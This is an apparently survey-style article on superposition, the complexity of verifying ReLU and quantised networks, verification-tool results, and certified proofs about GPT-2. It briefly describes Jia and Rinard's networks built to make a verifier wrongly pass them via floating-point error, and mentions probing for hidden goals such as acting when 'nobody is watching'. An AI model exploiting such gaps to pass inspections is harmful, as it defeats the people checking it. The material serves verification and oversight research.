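A robot that stores "parcel on board" and "at the depot" also has to combine them into "unload now". Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can perform computations on features in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse enough, the network approximated the absolute values well by sharing its neurons among many features.

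Computing features takes much more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of "A and B" combinations. A layer of width d can store a number of yes-or-no features that grows exponentially with d, but a network with a fixed number of such layers can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new ones. A network built for one particular list may exceed this limit.

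It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such solutions. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 separate features, and it beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found in 2026 that the advantage came from an accidental mixing of features in the training target and vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks without the mixing. A network trained on squared error handled only half the features. One trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large individual mistakes more heavily, learned a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output moved with it in every pair they tested.

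Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear probe can read the combination of every pair of features from a suitable random network with no training. This can mislead anyone looking for a network's goals, because a probe for "the door is open and nobody is watching" might succeed even if the network never uses that combination.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things, even when no features overlap, so polysemanticity alone doesn't establish superposition, though people often infer one from the other. For example, if two features lie on orthogonal axes and both are rotated by 45 degrees, their directions become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron, or coordinate, now responds to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, so a probe along either one reads its feature exactly, regardless of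 the other's value. When both features are active at strength 1, the vector is (0, 1.41), and its inner product with (0.71, 0.71) is 1, apart from rounding.

An engineer can completely undo this kind of mixing by choosing new axes. That is impossible with three features in two dimensions, because a probe that read one feature and ignored the other two would have to be orthogonal to both of their directions, and only the zero vector in a plane is orthogonal to both. Mixed neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that training can leave them there even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to mixing in a real trained network.

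### A Bloom filter has the same problem

Engineers have used a version of superposition in ordinary bits since 1970, so it does not depend on continuous numbers. Their method, the Bloom filter, is a compact record of which items belong to a set. It starts as a row of zeros. To store an item, a program applies several hash functions, which are fixed rules that each map the item to a seemingly random position, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the program checks whether all of its positions contain a 1.

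Suppose a robot records the places it has visited in a ten-bit Bloom filter. "Depot" sets bits 2 and 5, and "lab" sets bits 5 and 9. If "office" corresponds to bits 2 and 9, both are already set, so a lookup will wrongly show that the robot has visited the office. According to the formula in *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters* (2019), keeping such false positives to 1% takes about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items' names are.

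Bloom filters resemble superposition mathematically. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, write Bloom filters and codes made of +1s and −1s in the same form. Each item is a random vector, and a set is the sum of its items' vectors, which some of the codes then cap or round. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) calls the Bloom filter the simplest case of computing in superposition. A standard Bloom filter never misses a stored item, since storing only turns bits on, whereas the negative overlaps in a network can hide an active feature. This difference is a design choice, as *Autoscaling Bloom Filter* (2017) describes a variant that accepts some misses in return for fewer false positives.

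Interference comes from storing more features than there are dimensions, and superposition does not require continuity. The coin-flip directions above have only two possible values per entry, and the limit on linear probes that Garg and colleagues proved also applies when every feature is either on or off. Continuity also does not produce superposition by itself. The toy networks trained on features that were never absent had continuous activations, yet they gave each feature that they stored its own dimension.

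Continuous feature strengths make interference harder to remove. With three yes-or-no features in the plane, lowering the detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 lets it detect every feature that appears alone and both features in every pair, with no false alarms. If strengths can vary, a feature of strength 0.8 next to one of strength 1 produces a reading of only 0.3, and the detector misses it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allowed only strengths of 0 and 1 in their theorems for a similar reason, since arbitrarily weak features would have made exact detection impossible.

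A larger difference is that whoever builds a Bloom filter has its hash functions, and can look up any item and calculate the error rate in advance. A network's feature directions come out of training, and nobody has a list of them. Engineers would lack such a list even if training produced bits instead of continuous values.

### From toy models to language models

In a toy model, the experimenters choose the features, so they can compare what the network stores with the correct answer. Nobody has such an answer for a language model. The theorems describe which arrangements are possible, but a trained network need not use any of them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

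Indirect evidence suggests that language models pack many features into few dimensions. If a layer holds many overlapping features, a model's error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/d as its width d grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* tested this prediction on open language models and found that error fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the predicted rate. But the analysis treated each word or word fragment as one feature and examined only the final layer, which turns vectors into predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that the sum of three neurons' activations in a language model picked out a particular compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. They interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

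Language models appear to represent the days of the week and the months as points on a circle. A circle takes two dimensions, so these features don't fit the linear picture, in which each feature is a single direction. Researchers have changed a model's answers by editing those two dimensions, but they still dispute whether the circle is one feature or several overlapping ones.

The largest gap is that researchers can't tell whether a list of a network's features is complete. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list because only that could support a claim that no feature stands for, say, manipulating the user. Theory gives upper limits on how many features a layer could hold, but not the number a particular trained layer holds. Sparse autoencoders can propose candidate features, but researchers choose how many entries an autoencoder's dictionary has before training it. One dictionary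 for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about 12 million were ever active, but neither figure is a count of the model's features.

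## Whether discrete networks are easier to verify in theory

An engineer can try to prove that a network meets a specification about its inputs and outputs without a list of its features, but the proof may take an impractical amount of work. Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, helps explain why. For ReLU networks, most of the difficulty comes from many on-or-off choices rather than from continuous numbers, and rounding the network's numbers does not remove those choices.

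### The reachability problem

The reachability problem is to decide whether any input in a given set makes a network produce an output in another given set. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies this problem for sets described by linear inequalities, which compare a weighted sum with a constant, as in 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. To verify the parcel robot, an engineer chooses a set of forbidden outputs, for example all speeds above 0.5 when the allowed inputs place a rack within a metre. The robot meets the specification if no allowed input produces a forbidden output.

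Reachability is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A completed sudoku is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem could therefore be used to solve all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

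For reachability, a "yes" answer means that the robot can misbehave, and a counterexample proves it. The engineer hopes for a "no", but that answer may have no short proof, so a proof of safety can be far longer than a proof of failure.

### Guessing which units are on

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the certificate is the offending input, since anyone can run the network on it and check the result. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument. Nobody had ruled out networks that misbehave only on inputs with so many digits that they take too long to write down.

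They used a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are on. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, one ReLU and the output

y = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

If the ReLU is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. Suppose outputs of 0.6 or more are forbidden. A forbidden output would require x to be at most 0.5 and at least 0.6 with the ReLU off, or at least 0.5 and at most 0.4 with it on. Both are impossible, so these two checks verify the network for every input.

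The same method works for larger networks. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any numbers satisfy the resulting list of linear inequalities. If a solution exists, a standard theorem guarantees one with reasonably few digits, which also repairs the original argument. The list can include linear conditions on hidden activations, so checking a specification that uses a linear probe for "person ahead" is also in NP.

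Verification is hard because the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Ten ReLUs have 1,024 patterns, which a computer can check one by one, but a layer of 512 has about 10^154. Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability can be decided in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many inputs and purely linear units the network has.

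A small number of inputs also helps, because most patterns then never occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. A hundred neurons give a hundred lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 conceivable patterns can occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general limit, which is on the order of n^(hd) regions for d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each. A program can go through them all if d and h are small, but not if the input is a camera image with thousands of pixels.

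### Encoding a logic puzzle in a network

The standard way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Sälzer and Lange used 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "A or B or not C".

The translation turns each variable into a network input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. It has to exclude the values in between, which linear inequalities cannot do alone, because any list of them that allows both 0 and 1 also allows ½. A single ReLU is enough. For x between 0 and 1,

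x − ReLU(2x − 1) = min(x, 1 − x)

The output of the small network above rises from 0 at x = 0 to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so requiring the output to be at most 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. An earlier proof by Katz and colleagues used a faulty component that accepted every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with the negative of this network's function, built from two ReLUs.

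The clauses need no ReLUs at all. "A or B or not C" becomes

a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1

When the inputs are 0 or 1, the left side counts how many of the clause's three parts are true. It is 0 for a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, and at least 1 for every other combination. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 100 inputs, 100 ReLUs and 500 outputs, one per variable and one per clause. Some input meets all 500 requirements exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

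The puzzle is hard only because the ReLUs force each variable to one of two values. Without them it is trivial, because setting every variable to ½ gives each clause of any 3-SAT formula a sum of 1.5, which is more than enough. This works even when no choice of true and false satisfies the formula. An example is the set of eight clauses that use A, B and C with every combination of negations, from "A or B or C" to "not A or not B or not C", where each choice of true and false violates exactly one clause.

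Similarly, linear programming takes polynomial time when the unknowns are real numbers, but becomes NP-complete when some of them must be whole numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) cite this in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* as an example of how computational hardness is often linked to discreteness. If every input has a limited range, verifiers can rewrite reachability as a linear program with one extra whole-number unknown per ReLU to record whether the unit is on.

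ReLU is a continuous function, and the on-off choices come from the bend in its graph, so it would be too strong to conclude that continuity is harmless and discreteness causes the difficulty. A network whose activation functions were all straight lines would be easy to verify, but it could compute only a single linear function, however many layers it had.

Even very simple networks are hard to verify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output that must stay below a threshold. Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability remains NP-hard when every weight and offset is limited to three values (0, one fixed negative number and one fixed positive number). If the specification may use weighted sums of outputs, the problem is NP-hard with only two values, c and −c.

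### Rounding all the numbers

A quantised network restricts both its weights and its activations to a small finite set of values, often the 256 that eight bits can represent. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, but as with 16-bit activations, there are usually far too many to check one by one.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) concluded in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that quantisation makes verification harder. They proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much harder problems. Their specifications could refer to individual bits of the output. For example, a specification could require the output to be even, which no list of linear inequalities can express.

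The proof starts from formulas such as "for every A there is a B such that …". A solution to one of these is a table that gives the right B for each case. With 30 "for every" variables, the table can have 2^30 entries, about a billion. The proof stores the whole table in a single number with one bit per entry, which makes the number far wider than any that processors use. The problem statement stays short because it includes only the number's width, 1,073,741,824 bits, which takes ten digits to write.

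Alsmann and colleagues examined the factors behind this result separately. In one version of the problem, the network is already quantised, so its description contains numbers of the width that the hardware uses. In another, the network has exact weights, and a separate instruction specifies the width at which to run it. The table gives their results, along with earlier ones by Henzinger and colleagues and by Sälzer and Lange.

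| Numbers in the network | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | not applicable |
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, any floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

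Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, while floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with an exponent that moves the point. In the last row, adding two numbers may require shifting one by a huge number of places, so the method that Alsmann and colleagues used for the two rows above does not work.

In Alsmann and colleagues' table, the problem reaches PSPACE only when it combines bit-level specifications with a separately given width. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, since they attribute the extra hardness to the richer specification language. Henzinger and colleagues had attributed it to the quantised network, because checking the bit-level formula alone is only an NP problem. Verifying a network at the precision of the chip it runs on is NP-complete with either type of specification.

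The proof that verification stays in NP is simpler for quantised networks than for networks with exact numbers. Every input has a limited number of digits, so the input itself can serve as the certificate, as Katz and colleagues originally proposed. The hardness proof also carries over, because the encoding of 3-SAT needs only small, simple numbers that even coarse arithmetic can represent exactly.

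Rounding can still make a proof harder to find. A ReLU has two straight pieces, but Henzinger and colleagues point out that its rounded version is a staircase, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. An eight-bit unit can have 256 steps, and methods based on linear programming work poorly with so many pieces. Binarised networks, which use only two values, avoid the staircase, but *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that their verification has scaled even worse than that of real-valued networks.

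Discreteness has a clearer theoretical advantage when a network contains smooth curves. Transformers usually use exponentials in attention, and an exponential cannot be divided into finitely many straight pieces, so guessing which units are on no longer reduces the problem to linear programming. If the same network runs with rounded numbers, a certificate can again be an input that anyone can test, and the problem stays in NP as long as each rounded function can be computed in polynomial time.

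### Why ordinary programs can be harder still

Programs made of discrete symbols can be much harder to verify than a ReLU network. Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 about properties of what a program computes. If some programs in a general-purpose language have such a property and others don't, the problem of deciding which programs have it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program.

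Suppose a robot's controller runs another program, P, and then drives the robot into a rack if P ever finishes. A verifier that could always determine whether such a controller is safe could also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P.

A finite ReLU network cannot have a problem of this kind, because it always produces its output after a fixed number of steps. A computer could in principle try every on-off pattern of its ReLUs, so reachability is decidable. According to Sälzer and Lange, reaching a bad state in a discrete program may take a path of any length, whereas the number of layers fixes the length of a path through a network. They attribute the difficulty with networks to the range of values at each layer.

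Undecidability comes from unlimited time and memory, so it does not affect a program with finitely many states, such as the textbook delivery robot. Finite symbolic systems can still be hard to analyse. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS-style planner can reach its goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every fact is either true or false. Thirty such facts give about a billion states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them.

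Continuous numbers can also supply the unlimited memory. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a finite network that feeds its activations back into itself can imitate any computer program if the activations have unlimited precision, because a single activation can then store unlimited data in its digits. Questions about the long-run behaviour of such networks are undecidable. But unlimited precision is an idealisation, and the result no longer holds when each activation is stored in 16 bits.

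Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for every program, but engineers only need a proof for the program they are writing. They can limit its loops, state what each part must guarantee and rewrite any part that is hard to prove correct. The plan validator with a machine-checked proof is an example. Verifying a trained network is decidable in principle, but nobody arranged its weights to make a proof short.

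### What the refuted hypothesis leaves behind

An NP-complete problem could have an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, far fewer than 2^n, even if it has no polynomial-time algorithm. Because NP-completeness does not rule this out, theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables.

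The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic released another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the number of steps as roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

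for some constant C. The fraction eventually shrinks towards 0, but very slowly. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97.

The new algorithms have no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that OpenAI's fastest version tries every possibility on formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin, in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), improved Anthropic's method, but even in a favourable case it overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^420 clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

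Many lower bounds assumed the refuted hypothesis, including one for ReLU verification. Froese and colleagues had used it to show that going through all the linear regions of a network is essentially the best possible method. Their proof no longer supports that conclusion, though it may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. Any claim that relied on the hypothesis to show that verification must take exponential time in the number of ReLUs has also lost its support.

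If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, NP-completeness still holds, because its proof relies only on the translation from 3-SAT. Froese and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption called FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm has a running time bounded by a function of the number of inputs, d, multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but the reverse implication is not known, so the assumption, and with it this result, could hold even if the hypothesis is false.

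Researchers are already rebuilding many of the lost bounds on other assumptions. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^c) steps on formulas of length L, for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The encoding above uses one ReLU per variable, so if the hypothesis holds, their general rule implies that no algorithm can verify every network with r ReLUs in 2^(r^0.99) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes another proposed hypothesis, about finding groups of mutually connected points in a grid. It would also restore the bound of Froese and colleagues, whose proof starts from a closely related problem.

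Faster 3-SAT algorithms do not automatically make verification faster. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that some problems do benefit, such as choosing the fewest points that touch every line of a network diagram, because they can be translated into 3-SAT without adding many variables. Fortnow points out that the travelling salesman problem does not benefit, because its translation adds too many. Verification probably doesn't either, since a translation would have to represent the arithmetic of every unit bit by bit.

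### Worst cases and typical cases

All these theorems concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time verifier must fail on some networks. The 3-SAT encoding shows how to build difficult networks on purpose, but not that a network trained to steer a robot resembles them. Henzinger and colleagues noted in 2020 that tools for real-valued networks already handled more than toy examples even though the problem is NP-complete, and 3-SAT solvers likewise handle many large formulas.

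One reason is that most specifications cover only a small region of inputs, where many units never switch. The sum in the robot's neuron from earlier, 0.5 × distance + 2 × turn, can range from −1 to 3.5, so the unit can be on or off. If the specification covers only turns from 0 to 1, the sum is at least 1 and the unit is always on. This halves the number of on/off patterns the verifier may have to try. If simple bounds show that all but 20 of 512 units never switch, about a million patterns remain instead of 10^154.

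The theorems do not predict how many units will remain undecided in a trained network. They also do not show whether exact or quantised networks are typically harder to verify, because two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time on the cases engineers have in practice.

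## What verification tools can prove in practice

Current tools can settle many questions about networks much larger than 512 ReLUs, even though a network of that size already has far too many on-off patterns to try one by one. The tools calculate bounds that cover many patterns at once, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

### Bounding and splitting

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs:

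y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network computes the absolute value of x, so y always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5. Interval arithmetic, which calculates a separate range for every unit, gives each ReLU a range of 0 to 1 and therefore gives y a range of 0 to 2. That range is correct but too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation ignores that the two ReLUs are never both positive.

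A tool can then split the inputs at x = 0. If x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the same holds with the two ReLUs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so they prove that y ≤ 1.5.

Researchers call the layer-by-layer calculation "bound propagation" and call its combination with splitting "branch and bound". Once the bounds prove the property for one case, the tool drops that case and every on-off pattern in it. Otherwise, it splits the case again or looks for a counterexample there. Tools tend to split the input ranges when a network has few inputs. For images, they usually split on single ReLUs, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases.

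### Bounds with adjustable slopes

The best tools bound each ReLU with sloping lines instead of fixed numbers, a method called linear relaxation. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. In the network above, the two upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds them, x cancels and the sum is 1, which proves y ≤ 1 without any split. This works because the lines preserve how both ReLUs depend on x, which interval arithmetic loses.

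For the lower bound there is a choice. The line αz stays below ReLU(z) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Take the small network from the hardness proof, y = x − ReLU(2x − 1), with x between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with its lower bound gives

y ≤ x − α(2x − 1) = α + (1 − 2α)x

The right-hand side is at most α or 1 − α, whichever is larger. A slope of 0 proves only that y ≤ 1, a slope of 0.3 proves y ≤ 0.7, and a slope of 0.5 proves y ≤ 0.5, which is the true maximum. A tool can find the best slope by calculating how the bound changes with α (the gradient) and moving α in the direction that tightens the bound. It can adjust thousands of slopes at once, much as training adjusts weights.

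Besides letting one inequality cover infinitely many inputs, continuity supplies gradients, which guide both the tightening of bounds and the search for counterexamples.

Some tools instead use zonotopes, shapes made of a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a zonotope passes through a layer's weighted sums exactly. Any looseness therefore comes from the ReLUs, and it builds up over many layers, so tools still need to split.

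### The 2026 competition

The annual contest VNN-COMP tests the limits of these methods. In 2026 it compared 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so they reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

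The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound. It also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the 2026 regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. About a third of these came from safeNLP, the chatbot filter benchmark.

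Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The organisers counted no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. α,β-CROWN's error was on a benchmark where the proposers had hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Any proof these tools claim depends on a large program that may have bugs, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

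A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple shows how much splitting matters. It uses adjustable slopes but never splits, and it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Several tools that split, including the winner, proved all 139.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
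|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binarised traffic sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

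Some proposers left out questions that simple methods could answer, so these numbers do not show how often tools succeed on ordinary questions.

### Larger networks, smaller claims

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and a few never finished. The winning tool in the 2026 competition settled each one within the 116-second limit. The same tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone is no longer the main obstacle. But those properties only require the network to keep the same classification when particular photographs are altered slightly, and in the easiest cases only one pixel may change.

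The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. They are nearly two thousand times smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify. Their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier, but the winner still left 77 of the 200 questions undecided. Attention multiplies activations by each other and passes the results through exponentials, and straight lines fit both operations less well than a ReLU.

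A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but that result may not be reliable. The benchmark's proposers had removed questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining questions may not expose false proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Verification tools can prove properties that cover every situation only for small networks. One benchmark, cersyve, tests controllers for simple machines whose state is described by two to six numbers. Its properties must hold across the whole range of states, and one requires that a machine inside the safe region stay there. Such properties are much closer to a goal than a guarantee about one photograph is. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and the winning tool proved six of the 12 properties and found counterexamples to the other six.

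Engineers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which rewards it for having tight bounds. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks still timed out. One network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66.0% the tool could prove that the network would still classify the image correctly after any change of at most 2/255 of the full range to each colour value. When the allowed change was four times larger, the corresponding network classified only 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove this robustness for only 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same pictures correctly, so certified training considerably reduces accuracy.

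### Binarised and quantised networks

No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the binarised traffic sign networks, but the winning tool refuted 36 of them, so at most nine were true. The result therefore mostly reflects how easily these networks' answers change, and isn't strong evidence that discrete networks are harder to verify. The other nine properties do suggest some difficulty, since they remained undecided after the time limit of eight minutes each.

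The real-valued networks for CIFAR-100 have more parameters, and the winner proved 127 properties of them. But they differ from the traffic sign networks in architecture, training, pictures and how much the pictures may be changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of binarisation.

The 3-SAT benchmark is discrete in a different sense, because its networks compute with real numbers but its specification restricts every input to 0 or 1, as in the encoding used for the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, but each puzzle has at most 100 variables, which is small for a dedicated 3-SAT solver. The result shows that the tools can handle discrete choices, but it doesn't show that such choices are easy in general.

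Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by verifying real-valued and quantised versions of four small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The tools failed to prove or refute a larger share of cases for the quantised versions, which suggests that rounding makes verification harder. Part of the difference may come from the tools, since researchers have spent much less effort on verifying quantised networks.

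Their other experiments show that continuous methods help even when every number in the network is an integer. They checked whether small changes to the pixels could alter the answer of a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. Integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions to a list of inequalities, ran out of time on 97 of 100 images. When the researchers first calculated bounds as if the numbers were continuous, only 16 images timed out. The search for counterexamples also needed a continuous approximation. A rounding function, like a threshold unit, is flat between its jumps, so its gradient can't guide the search. The researchers rounded the values as usual but calculated the gradient as if rounding had a slope of 1.

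When the pixels could change twice as much, verification of the same network still left 82% of the images undecided after 30 minutes each.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds its results to floating-point numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves 100 million unchanged, because the nearest larger number available is 100,000,008. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

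- (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0
- 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Two programs can run the same network on the same input and get different outputs, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for either of them.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. Jia and Rinard took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust and efficiently found inputs that contradicted the claim. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results, so such a network could pass an inspection it should fail.

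Jia and Rinard argue that a reliable verifier must either model each rounding step exactly or allow for the worst error that step could cause. It must also account for rounding in its own calculations. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers cannot remove the borderline cases near thresholds, but they make their verdicts reproducible by testing every counterexample with one fixed version of the software.

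Discrete arithmetic has an advantage because adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers fit into the available bits. Huang and colleagues encoded the rounding rules of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, so their proofs apply to the integers the network actually computes. Engineers can get bounds more easily for a real-valued network, but they have to show separately that the proof holds for the arithmetic the machine performs.

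### Proofs about language models

The largest complete language model in this research is GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certified that GPT-2's choice of the next token, a word or word fragment, stays the same when the vectors for the input tokens change slightly. They knew of no earlier result of this kind for a complete model of that size.

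The method keeps its bounds tight by using facts about how transformers work. For example, the attention weights over the tokens of a text always add up to 1. Suppose the bounds allow the first token a weight of 0.5 to 0.7, the second 0.2 to 0.5 and the third 0.1 to 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges would let the first two tokens tie at 0.5. But the first token takes at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.1, so the second can have at most 0.4, and the first always gets the most attention.

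The certified region is very small. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the changes they typically allowed, 0.001 to 0.002 in each coordinate, were 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Although the region contains infinitely many vectors, none of them corresponds to text other than the original, so the guarantee does not cover replacing even a single word.

The certificates for the complete model also fall short of strict proofs. To get useful bounds, the researchers estimated part of the approximation error from samples and doubled the estimate for safety. They found no counterexample when they attacked 450 cases, but a strict guarantee would need looser bounds that hold regardless of the samples. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases at about 45 minutes each, and attacks and random sampling found no violation in 90.9%.

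Zhang and colleagues obtained strict proofs for the first layer's attention, which consists of several parallel parts called heads. Earlier research had identified two heads in this layer that detect repeated words, and both seem to do the same job on unaltered inputs. The researchers tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name, allowing changes of 0.0005. For one head, they proved in all 60 cases that the token receiving the most attention stays the same. For the other, they could prove this in only one case.

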